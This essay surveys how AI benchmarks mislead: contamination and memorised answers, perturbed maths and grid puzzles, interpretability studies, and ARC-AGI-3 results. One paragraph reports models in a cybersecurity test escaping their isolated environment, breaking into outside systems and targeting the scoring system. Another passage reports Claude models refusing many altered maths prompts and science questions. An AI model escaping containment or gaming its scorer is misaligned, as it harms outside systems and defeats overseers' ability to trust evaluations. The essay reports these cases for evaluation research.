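An exam is also a poor measure of ability if the student has seen the answers. Researchers call this contamination, which usually means that test questions are in a model's training data. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) distinguishes five ways information about an answer can reach a model.

| Route | Example | Does keeping the test private prevent it? |
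|---|---|---|
| Direct | The training data include the questions and answers | Yes |
| Derivative | The training data include the case report behind a medical question | No |
| Temporal | The model learned the outcome of an event it has to predict | No |
| Distributional | A new question follows a very familiar pattern | No |
| Acquired | The model finds the answer during the test, perhaps online | Not by itself |

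A model that has already read the case report can fairly pass a test meant to measure medical knowledge, but not one meant to measure diagnosis. Angulo and colleagues also note that simple searches for matching text miss reworded questions. In an earlier experiment, training a fairly small model on reworded test questions raised its score to the level of GPT-4.

One way to detect contamination is to prompt a model to reproduce test material from memory. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes such a test on a benchmark of 500 real programming problems from public projects. Three models were prompted over as many as 15 turns by GPT-5, which adjusted its prompts to elicit details. Given only a problem's ID, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the problem and its official solution, including line numbers. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5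 also reproduced solutions.

Remembering answers doesn't necessarily raise a model's score, but OpenAI found evidence that it did for GPT-5.2. The model solved 31 problems that had seemed almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. The hidden tests for one of them required a setting called "edit_only", which the description did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the fact that the project had introduced this setting around that time.

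Another way to detect memorization is to hide one of the options in a multiple-choice question and ask the model to supply it. A model that often reproduces the exact wording has probably seen the questions before. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) used this method on Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and all three correctly guessed far fewer options in newly generated questions than in established benchmarks. They still guessed some of the new options, perhaps because the options followed a pattern, so the method can wrongly suggest that a model has seen a question.

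Outsiders usually can't check such results against the training data because companies don't fully disclose it. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) applied two detectors to models from Google, Alibaba and Meta. It found signs of contamination in most of the model families, but described the signs as suggestive rather than definitive. Failing to find contamination doesn't prove that there was none.

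Writing new questions is a better safeguard. *GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026) describes a benchmark of 820 original problems, all kept private until after the first tests. In one, a historian asks about a meeting described in a letter dated 1955, but the letterhead has a ZIP code, which the United States introduced only in 1963. A model must notice that the letter is probably a fake. The problems took about 11 hours of work each, or some 9,000 hours in all.

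The first models tested can't have trained on these problems, but 615 are now public, so later models might. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that a benchmark that isn't in training data now may be added later. The other 205 problems remain private, so a model that does much better on the public ones has probably seen them.

New questions can't remove every advantage of training on similar material. Even if no questions leak, developers who keep trying to raise their score on a benchmark will tend to choose methods that suit it. Asking about something nobody knows yet removes more of these advantages, which is partly why proofs of open conjectures are such strong evidence.

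Models that can act also need supervision during the test. Angulo and colleagues report that in July 2026, models taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their isolated environment and broke into outside systems. The company running the test first said that the break-in had reached an answer key, but independent investigators found that the models were targeting the scoring system. Isolating the test from the internet did not guarantee sound results.

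### The wider quality of benchmarks

Contamination is only one reason a benchmark may not measure what its name suggests. Bean and colleagues looked for others in their 2025 review. They searched 46,114 papers from leading conferences and found 2,189 that mentioned both benchmarks and language models in their titles or abstracts. An AI model and then human reviewers narrowed these down to 445, nearly all of which had a weakness in at least one area.

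About 22% of the benchmarks had no definition of what they measured. Of the rest, 61.2% were defined as measuring a combination of abilities, which a single score can't separate. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Only 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models, though chance can easily change a ranking. For example, if a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, its score has a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

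Bean and colleagues advise benchmark makers to define the ability being tested, check for contamination, examine errors and explain why the questions represent that ability. They apply this advice to GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. The problems were newly written, and GSM8K's makers described its scope clearly and recognised that arithmetic slips could hide good reasoning. But the problems also require reading comprehension, and models scored significantly lower on similar new problems that other researchers wrote. Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is generally a valid test of school mathematics, but that more evidence is needed to treat it as a test of logical reasoning in general.

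The review covers papers up to 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, so it doesn't show how good the most prominent tests of 2026 are. Its reviewers also agreed only moderately when two assessed the same paper. Still, most of the gaps it found are omissions that anyone can check, such as a missing definition or margin of error.

A benchmark can also cover its subject unevenly. In *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal features to see which concepts ten common benchmarks tested. A few concepts, including English football, appeared very often, while most appeared rarely. They also cite a study in which a model scored 54% overall on a mathematics benchmark but between 27% and 74% on individual topics.

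### When a test understates a machine

Human assumptions can lower a machine's score as well as raise it. Millière and Rathkopf call this kind of error anthropocentric bias. In one form, auxiliary oversight, researchers take a failure as proof that the machine lacks an ability when something else about the test caused the failure.

In one experiment on sentences with clauses nested inside other clauses, people did better than language models at matching verbs to distant subjects. The people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received none. When Andrew Lampinen gave the models a few examples first, they did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced. The original comparison had partly measured familiarity with the task.

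Limits on computation can hide an ability even in a model that writes out no intermediate steps. One experimental model repeatedly updates its internal state before it answers. It was asked which objects were too big when someone had to buy larger jars for some glow sticks. After a few updates it wrongly chose the jars, but after more it correctly chose the glow sticks.

Memorised answers can also interfere with a model's performance. In experiments on a simple form of arithmetic, a neural network learned a general method but kept making mistakes on new sums because of answers it had memorised earlier. Its performance improved later in training as those answers disappeared.

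Scoring rules cause some of the largest errors. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes tests of Claude Fable 5, which refuses some scientific questions for safety reasons. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 93.18% when another Claude model answered the questions it refused. When the testers counted refusals as failures, its score fell to 55.56% and its rank fell from second to 94th. Neither score measures only what Claude Fable 5 knows, because the first includes another model's answers and the second depends partly on how often it refuses.

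The programming benchmark that OpenAI investigated had faulty scoring as well as leaked solutions. Engineers examined 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a particular function name that the problem never mentioned, and others checked for features that the problem didn't request. These flaws affect about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, so a model working only from the descriptions could hardly score much above 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%. The benchmark could therefore lower a model's score by rejecting good solutions and raise it by rewarding memorized ones, and readers could not tell from the total how much each had contributed.

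The other bias Millière and Rathkopf describe, mechanistic chauvinism, is dismissing an ability because a machine achieves it in an unfamiliar way. A model might add numbers by a method no person uses and still be good at addition. The definition of potemkin understanding avoids this mistake because it depends on whether a machine's answers are correct, whatever method produced them. To tell an unfamiliar method from a table of memorised sums, researchers have to set problems whose answers could not already be in the table.

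## Whether models' concepts hold up when problems change

Changing an old problem is a simple way to make one that a model can't have memorised. A child who understands a sum about apples can also do it with pears, or with different numbers. If a model can solve only the original, it probably remembered the answer or relied on a quirk of the wording.

### Small kiwis

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), a group based mostly at Apple, made such changes to GSM8K, the benchmark of grade-school word problems. They turned 100 of the problems into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, and filled in each template 50 times. The resulting 5,000 problems required the same steps as the originals. The group gave them to 25 models, along with eight worked examples.

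"GSM-Symbolic" made some math problems harder by adding conditions, such as a discount on a large phone bill, and made others misleading by adding a statement that didn't affect the answer. In one of the misleading problems, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five smaller ones and answered 185.

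| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were copying steps from similar problems in their training data rather than reasoning logically. For instance, models often turned any mention of a discount into a multiplication. Several models did no better on a problem with a misleading, irrelevant statement after seeing eight solved versions without that statement, although some weaker models improved a lot.

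School problems rarely include irrelevant numbers, so a pupil might also wonder whether the five small kiwis mattered. Mirzadeh and colleagues compared the models with an imagined student rather than with real students. Other mistakes are harder to excuse. In one problem, Liam buys school supplies at today's prices, and the text includes the irrelevant detail that prices were 10% lower last year. When asked what Liam should pay now, o1-preview calculated last year's total.

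The effect of new names and numbers is less certain than it looks. A model that does badly on one version of a problem will probably do badly on the other 49, so 5,000 answers provide less evidence than 5,000 independent ones would. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) allowed for this when they retested 20 of the models, and found a statistically significant change in only eight. The new problems also tended to contain larger numbers, which accounted for the change in four of the eight. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that the drops they reported would not be significant under a different statistical test. But Długosz and colleagues left out the misleading problems, where the drops were far larger.

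### Newer models

*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) reports tests on variations of the same 100 problems. Irrelevant context caused a collapse only in GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model that had also done badly on Apple's misleading problems. The stronger models mostly handled rewording and format changes.

*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) applies stranger changes to problems from the AIME mathematics competition. One change inserts "not not" before numbers and adjectives. Another replaces words with their opposites and supplies a dictionary for translating them back. Others mix the words of two problems or write the text in a zigzag. The prompt always explains how to recover the original.

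GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly maintained their performance on the altered prompts. Claude Opus 4.6 refused many of them, so its results are weak evidence of its mathematical ability. The five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, did much worse, with average drops of up to 54% and total failure on some of the changes. A few of these failures may have had nothing to do with mathematics, because the testers counted an answer as wrong if the model reached its limit on output length.

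Golikov and colleagues also gave models several ordinary problems in a row and scored only the last. All the open-weight models they tested did worse on a problem when it followed others than when it appeared alone. The models evidently got some problems wrong that they could solve, apparently because their work on the earlier problems interfered.

These experiments suggest that the best models no longer depend much on familiar wording. They are weaker evidence that the models can solve unfamiliar problems, because unscrambling an AIME question produces the published original, and a model that remembers the answer can still give it. The new proofs from 2026 are better evidence of this, though only for mathematics.

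### Right answers from unintended rules

A model can solve a new problem using a rule that would fail on the next one. Mitchell's group looked for such cases in the grid experiment mentioned earlier by asking for the rule as well as the answer. The experiment, reported in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025), used ConceptARC, a benchmark of 480 puzzles based on 16 simple concepts such as "inside and outside" and "same and different". Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the one rule that turns the left-hand grid in each pair into the right-hand one, then apply it to a new grid.

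The researchers tested OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. They gave the models the puzzles either as images or as text in which the digits 0 to 9 stood for colours. They then judged whether each rule the models stated was the intended one, an unintended one that fitted the examples, or wrong.

In one puzzle, Claude found the intended rule, which is to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini instead proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by the digits that stood for their colours, and removing the first two. This rule fitted every example but gave the wrong answer for the new grid. In another puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle. Claude chose a colour based on how often each digit appeared and which digit was larger, and happened to get the right answer.

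The table gives shares of all 480 puzzles, calculated from the published percentages. The models could run code in these tests.

| Model and input | Correct grid | Intended rule | Correct grid without the intended rule | Intended rule but wrong grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 76% | 57% | 21% | 2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text | 60% | 46% | 17% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, text | 55% | 57% | 11% | 13% |
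| o3, images | 29% | 40% | 9% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, images | 6% | 24% | 1% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, images | 7% | 14% | 3% | 10% |

On the text puzzles, o3 produced the correct grid far more often than Claude, but the two stated the intended rule equally often. With images, all three models found the intended rule more often than they produced the correct grid. A score can therefore overstate a model's grasp of a concept on one version of a test and understate it on another.

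People produced the correct grid for 73% of the puzzles, slightly fewer than o3 did from text. But people gave the intended rule with their correct grids more often than the models did. This comparison is not quite fair, because people saw images, and nobody has tested whether they would also take shortcuts if they saw digits. The researchers also couldn't classify about a fifth of the rules that people gave with correct grids.

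The digits themselves seem to matter. In a small follow-up, Beger and colleagues replaced them with symbols such as "?" and "&" in puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), François Chollet's collection of grid puzzles, on which ConceptARC is modelled. The new symbols carried the same information, but GPT-5.2's average score fell from 79% to 65%. Some of its success must have depended on the familiar digits, though most of it did not.

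Models also don't always give the same kind of rule when they repeat a puzzle. When the researchers gave each model 48 of the puzzles three times, its three rules for a puzzle fell into the same category only about 55% of the time. A model may find the intended rule in one run and a shortcut in another, so a single run can't show whether it has the concept.

### Using one rule in several ways

*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) tested whether newer models can do more with a rule than solve one puzzle, as a person who has worked out the rule usually can. The name refers to potemkin understanding, in which a model passes a test on a concept without having grasped it. For each ARC puzzle, a model had to write a program that carried out the rule, judge whether five examples followed it, make a new example, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from a finished grid to a possible starting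 grid.

The researchers tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, MiniMax M2.5 and Kimi K2.5, mostly on low reasoning settings. The models solved between 63% and 89% of 400 public puzzles in the ordinary way, but passed all five extra tasks on only 21% to 58%. On 50 new puzzles the researchers wrote, no model passed all five on more than 8%. Kimi had the lowest ordinary score on the public puzzles but passed all five tasks about as often as Claude and nearly twice as often as MiniMax.

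Part of the drop comes from requiring a model to pass all five tasks, since a model with an independent 85% chance of passing each would pass all five only about 44% of the time (0.85⁵). The study also has no human scores for the five tasks, and many people who can solve a grid puzzle can't write a program.

Beger and colleagues tried to distinguish unreliability from a failure to apply a rule in a new way. They retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles for which it had already passed all five tasks. It failed at least once in 25.5% of trials when it attempted each of the five tasks once, and in 20.2% when it attempted the same kind of task five times. Using a rule in different ways revealed more failures than repetition did, but not many more. Much of the problem is therefore that the model sometimes fails at tasks it can do.

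They also report that models contradict rules they have correctly written down. On the public puzzles, when a model's program was correct but its answer on another task was wrong, the program and the answer agreed 21% of the time. Low agreement is expected, because a correct program and a wrong answer should almost always disagree. The result does rule out the explanation that the model was following a mistaken rule.

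### Invented languages

Results on grid puzzles don't settle whether models handle meaning in language, where they have far more familiar patterns to draw on. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues designed tests for *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) in which those patterns lead to the wrong answer. Emily Bender and colleagues introduced the phrase "stochastic parrot" in 2021, and people now often use it for the idea that LLMs only reproduce statistical patterns in text. Zimmerman and colleagues tested a strong version of this idea, in which the patterns are superficial, such as which words tend to occur together.

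GPT-4o, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Qwen3 received rules for invented languages but no examples of correct output. Qwen3 was run both with and without written reasoning. Each model produced 50 outputs for each set of rules.

In one test, the prompt listed pairs of letters that are rare in English. One version described them as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in it. Another listed the same pairs but asked for a story in ordinary English. The rare pairs typically made up 57% of all letter pairs in GPT-4o's invented-language stories and 0.2% in its English stories. A model that only echoed its prompt would have used them about equally in both. Llama 3, which had no training in following instructions, showed no reliable difference between the two versions.

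In another test, the models had to add an irrelevant second verb to every main verb. This goes against a strong pattern in English, where neighbouring verbs usually have related meanings. When the prompt emphasised that the extra verb must be unrelated in meaning, every model chose less similar pairs.

The hardest tests involved translating between two invented languages. In one test, the ending "-qw" marked the past tense in the first language and the future in the second, so copying it across would change the meaning. Another had about 17 rules and required output in digits and punctuation that shared no characters with the prompt. Each translation received a score from 0 to 1 for its similarity to the correct one. The median score was 0.65 for Qwen3 with written reasoning, 0.06 for GPT-4o, and 0 for OLMo and Llama. Qwen3 sometimes translated perfectly.

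A model that knew only which symbols tend to go together would be extraordinarily unlikely to produce a perfect translation. Zimmerman and colleagues conclude that models can form abstractions based on meaning, but they do not conclude that models understand or reason as people do. Few sceptics would dispute this conclusion. Mitchell, for example, doubts that LLMs apply concepts reliably in new situations. Results on the hardest test fit her view and the opposing one equally well, because median scores were poor but models occasionally succeeded.

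Zimmerman and colleagues also warn against trusting benchmarks. The models had done well on standard tests, and Qwen3 had scored 90.9% on a revised version of MMLU, the multiple-choice exam. They think the contrast with their own results suggests that some benchmarks don't measure what they are meant to. That doesn't follow from the scores alone, because a person could read English very well and still struggle to apply 17 strange rules at once. Their better argument is that ordinary text can look right whether it comes from surface patterns or from a grasp of meaning. To distinguish the two, a test needs problems on which they would produce different answers, as Pfungst's tests of Clever Hans did.

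### Reading a model's internal states

Researchers can also look for concepts in the numbers inside a model. The usual method has four steps.

1. As a model reads, it represents each token by a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Layer after layer of the network updates this vector to take account of the surrounding text. In an example from Keller and Eisenmann, the vector for "bat" might begin with features of both sport and animals, and lose the animal ones if "baseball" appeared earlier.
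2. The researchers record the vectors at a chosen point, such as the end of the last example in a puzzle.
3. They compare the vectors that different inputs produce. Two vectors count as similar if they point in nearly the same direction.
4. They check whether the similarities follow a concept, such as removing objects, or something simpler, such as the size of the grid.

Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, used this method on several open-weight models. They wrote software that generates new puzzles around ConceptARC's 16 concepts, and made 1,600 of them. Each puzzle combines a layout, a way of selecting objects and an action, such as recolouring, removing or moving them. Because the software built the puzzles, the researchers knew exactly which of these each puzzle contained. They then measured:

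separation by action = probability that a puzzle's vector is closer to that of a puzzle with the same action than to that of a puzzle with a different action

A model whose vectors had nothing to do with actions would score 50%. In Qwen3.5-27B, the early layers grouped puzzles mainly by layout, and the later ones mainly by action. Separation by action peaked at 73.4%, while separation by the benchmark's own concepts, such as "inside and outside", was 64.5% at the same layer. When the researchers compared only puzzles that looked alike, separation by action was still 71.6%. Measurements of the grids' appearance alone gave about 60%. The model therefore seems to represent the actions themselves as well as the grids' appearance.

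A model can also represent a concept well but use it badly. Mondorf and colleagues trained a small network called VARC only on these puzzles, with three examples of each. Its representations scored 86.2% on separation by action, higher than Qwen3.5-27B's, but it answered only 17.6% of the puzzles correctly. When it was trained on 24 examples of each puzzle, its accuracy rose to 77.4%.

The study found that the models' representations correlate with their actions, but it didn't test whether the models use these representations to solve the puzzles. A model can contain information that it doesn't use. To find out whether a model uses a representation, researchers have to change the representation and see whether the model's actions change.

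### Planning a rhyme

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from 2024, produces its answers. The researchers broke the model's internal activity into "features", patterns that tend to appear with a particular idea, and traced how some features activate others. When the model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active before it answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced those features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". It had evidently identified the state first and then used it to find the capital, since with a memorised link from Dallas to Austin, the replacement would not have changed the answer in this way.

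They also asked the model to write rhyming couplets. In one, the first line ended with "grab it". Features for the word "rabbit" were active before the model began the second line, which ended with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed those features, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". Although the model produces one token at a time, it had chosen a rhyme in advance and written the line to end with it.

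A model's explanation may be correct without describing what the model did. In one example, a model added 36 and 59 by estimating the total along one pathway, working out the last digit along another, and combining the results to get 95. When asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school. The same caution applies to the rules that models stated for Mitchell's group. Beger and colleagues found that the stated rules matched the models' grids in more than 90% of the cases they checked, which makes the rules good evidence about the answers, but a different process could have produced the same grids.

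Anthropic's method works on a simplified copy of the model, and the researchers say it gave a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The experiments are strong evidence that the model used concepts and plans in particular cases, but they don't measure how often it does so.

### Orbits without gravity

Keyon Vafa and colleagues, in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), reached a less flattering result with a different kind of network. They trained it on the paths of planets in simulated solar systems until it could predict where a planet would go next very accurately. They wanted to know whether it had discovered Newton's law of gravity:

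F = G × m₁ × m₂ ÷ r²

Here F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

To find out, the researchers trained the network a little further on examples of forces and then had it predict others. A network that already relied on gravity to predict orbits should have learned this easily, but this one predicted the forces badly. The researchers also used software to find the formula that best described its predictions. This formula looked nothing like Newton's law, and it changed when they used a different sample of solar systems. They concluded that the network had learned shortcuts that suited its original task.

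The experiment shows that the network hadn't learned Newton's theory. In that respect it resembled Ptolemy's system of circles, which predicted the positions of planets but was no help with a new comet. The network could still have learned something simpler that applied to many orbits, as Kepler did when he used ellipses to predict orbits without knowing about gravity.

The experiments with orbits and rhymes are compatible because they tested different things. Anthropic looked for concepts that a language model used while doing a task, and Vafa and colleagues tested whether what a specialised network had learned would transfer to another task. A system that predicts accurately may have learned real concepts, but it hasn't necessarily found the underlying theory. Newton's law also appears many times in an LLM's training data, so the LLM's difficulty is more likely to be in recognising when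 the law applies.

Of these studies of internal states, only the one by Mondorf and colleagues covers models from 2026. Outsiders can't examine the leading commercial models this way because the companies don't release the models' internal numbers.

### Concepts that work some of the time

Mondorf and colleagues' scores suggest that a model can partly understand a concept. The researchers tested each puzzle's rule on ten different grids, and Qwen3.5-27B got about 63% of all the answers right. Two simple explanations of that score make very different predictions.

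| | At least one of ten grids right | All ten grids right |
|---|---|---|
| It fully understands 63% of the rules and none of the others | 63% of puzzles | 63% of puzzles |
| It has the same 63% chance on every grid | Nearly 100% | 1% |
| Actual result | 93% | 23% |

Neither explanation fits. The model seems to apply some rules reliably and many others only some of the time. A few of the failures may be slips, since a single wrong cell makes the whole grid count as wrong. But the model scored 83% on puzzles about the centre of a grid and only 33% on those about counting, so it probably also understands some concepts less well than others.

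A model may also fail because it lacks related knowledge, not the concept itself. Keller and Eisenmann describe a classic test of understanding false beliefs. A person finds a bag labelled "chocolate" that contains popcorn, and the question is what they think is inside. In 2023, Tomer Ullman changed the story so that the bag was transparent. GPT-3.5 had passed the original test but often failed to notice that the person could now see the popcorn. When another group spelled out in 2025 what a transparent bag lets a person see, many of the errors that models made on such altered stories disappeared. The models had some ability to reason about beliefs, but it failed when they didn't connect transparency with seeing.

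A model can therefore have a real concept and still apply it unreliably, just as people can. Students who understand percentages may apply them correctly in an exam but forget to use them in a shop.

One perfect translation or one planned rhyme is enough to refute the claim that models have no concepts at all, however often they fail elsewhere. But someone who wants to rely on a model needs to know how often its concepts work, and a list of successes can't show that. An ordinary benchmark score can't either, because a model that fully grasps some rules can score the same as one that half grasps them all. Testing each rule many times, as Mondorf and colleagues did, distinguishes the two.

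## Whether fast learning of new tasks shows general intelligence

A model that applies a concept reliably may have trained on millions of examples of it. François Chollet, who designed the ARC puzzles, therefore thinks skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence. Developers can make a system skilled at almost any single task by giving it training data or by building knowledge into the program, as the makers of Deep Blue did with chess. Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

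How efficiently a machine learns matters when nobody knows in advance which tasks it will face. If a company knows exactly which tasks those are, it can train the machine on them, even if the machine learns inefficiently.

### A formula for efficient learning

Chollet set out his view in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). In simplified form, his formula is:

intelligence = average over tasks of [value × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]

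- The tasks are those in a range that the tester chooses, such as everything people can do.
- Value is the weight the tester gives to reaching a set level of skill at a task.
- Generalisation difficulty is the share of a solution that the simplest account of the practice cases leaves out. It is zero if a rule that fits the practice cases is already enough.
- Priors are the share of a solution that the learner has at the start.
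- Experience is the useful information about the solution that the learner gains from practice.

Suppose Ana and Ben learn a new board game to the same standard. Ana has never played anything like it, while Ben has played dozens of similar games. With invented numbers, a value of 1 and a generalisation difficulty of 0.6 for both, the formula gives:

| Learner | Priors | Experience | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
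| Ana | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 ÷ 0.6 = 1.00 |
| Ben | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.6 ÷ 0.8 = 0.75 |

Ben needed only a fifth of Ana's practice, but Ana scores higher because she started with much less experience. Someone who watched them learn without knowing about Ben's earlier games would rank Ben higher.

Chollet measures these quantities by the lengths of computer programs, so nobody can calculate them, or Legg and Hutter's score, exactly. A practical test can control these quantities only roughly. Chollet's puzzles limit experience by giving only a few examples, and limit priors by relying on "core knowledge", meaning basic ideas about objects, shapes, simple physics and things that act with a purpose.

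### Puzzles with unknown rules

Chollet and Mike Knoop founded the ARC Prize Foundation (ARC Prize), which runs three tests. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes all three. ARC-AGI-1, from 2019, consists of puzzles on coloured grids of up to 30 by 30 cells. Here is an invented puzzle of the same kind, in which G is green, Y is yellow and a dot is black. The top row shows the starting grids and the bottom row the answers.

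```
Example 1      Example 2        New grid

. G G G .      G G G G . .      G G G . G G G .
. G . G .      G . . G . G      G . G . G . . .
. G G G .      G G G G . .      G G G . G G G .

. G G G .      G G G G . .
. G Y G .      G Y Y G . G             ?
. G G G .      G G G G . .
```

The first example is consistent with at least three rules: colouring the centre of the grid, colouring any gap between two green cells in a row, or filling the space that green encloses. The second example excludes the first two, because the yellow cells are off-centre and a gap near the right-hand edge stays black. In the new grid, the solver should therefore colour the one cell inside the ring on the left. The shape on the right has an opening, so nothing inside it changes.

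ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, uses the same format as ARC-AGI-1, but its puzzles often require several rules at once. People take about 300 seconds on average to solve one, compared with 30 seconds for ARC-AGI-1.

The winner of the first ARC competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the puzzles with a program that tried combinations of hand-written operations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports lower ARC-AGI-1 scores for two language models, 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 and 5% for GPT-4o in 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles.

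Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose faster. The foundation's *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports a best score of 24% in the 2025 competition, which limited competitors to a small computing budget. But by the end of December, the start-up Poetiq had reached 75% on the public puzzles with GPT-5.2, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025).

### Games without instructions

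ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with short games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and, depending on the game, can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player isn't told what the keys do or how to win. The foundation's prompt for models begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." In one game, tu93, the player has to discover that the grid is a maze with guards and moving patrols.

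To do well, a player has to work out how the game behaves by trying things, guess what counts as winning and plan how to get there. The first level is easy and reveals the controls. Later levels require the player to combine what they have learned so far, so someone who finishes one by luck is likely to get stuck on the next.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. It published 25 games and kept 110 private. It uses half of the private games to test commercial models and the other half for its competition.

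The score depends on the number of actions a system takes compared with people:

level score = (human actions ÷ system's actions)², up to a maximum of 115%

game score = sum of (level number × level score) ÷ sum of all level numbers

"Human actions" means the median number of actions taken by the people who completed the level. The printed formula applies the cap before squaring, which would allow a level to score 132%, but the accompanying text gives 115% as the maximum. A game's score also can't exceed the weighted share of its levels that the system completed. The final result is the average score over all games.

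A system can complete most of a game's levels and still get a low score. Suppose people need 10 actions for each of a game's five levels, and a system completes the first four in 20 actions each but fails the last. It scores (10 ÷ 20)² = 25% on each of the first four levels. Each level is weighted by its number, so the system's score for the game is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) × 25% ÷ 15, or about 17%.

A score of 100% is also well above what an ordinary person scores. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published records that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. Some testers gave up, and those who took twice the median number of actions on a level earned a quarter of the credit for that level.

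### From under 1% to 100%

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best commercial model scored 0.5%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recorded attempts by two slightly later models, which also scored under 1%. The models often worked out the immediate effect of an action correctly but misunderstood how the game as a whole worked.

Scores rose quickly from July onwards.

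| Date in 2026 | Model | Conditions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Private games, official test | 0.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Private games, official test | 7.8% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Public games, official test | 13.3% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Public games, reasoning retained | 38.3% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Private games, standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Private games, reasoning retained | 99.9% |
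| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | Standard harness | 81.2% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard harness | 70.3% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Reasoning retained | 100% |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the September scores. Faisal (2026) reports the December scores in *ARC Prize 2026*, a news report on the results of ARC Prize's annual competition. ARC Prize had scheduled the announcement of those results for December 4.

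Competitors had to submit systems that anyone could run offline. Faisal reports that four teams passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2, the threshold for the grand prize, and that Yi-Chia Chen came first with 91.25%. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) gives the same score. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, but nobody won its grand prize.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3. The entry tested its guesses about each game with short runs of actions and kept files of the rules it had confirmed, the guesses it had ruled out and any programs worth reusing. Its network did not train on the test games, so everything it learned about a new game was in those files and in the text it was working on.

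### Whether memory belongs to the model

Astra's scores of 62.7% and 99.9% come from the same model playing the same games through different harnesses. OpenAI had found a similar gap in July, and noticed that the official harness deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the model also lost access to the oldest part.

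OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One retains the model's reasoning, and the other, called compaction, replaces old material with a summary instead of deleting it. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the new score with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%. But the comparison is not fair, because the public games are easier than the private ones the foundation uses for its official scores.

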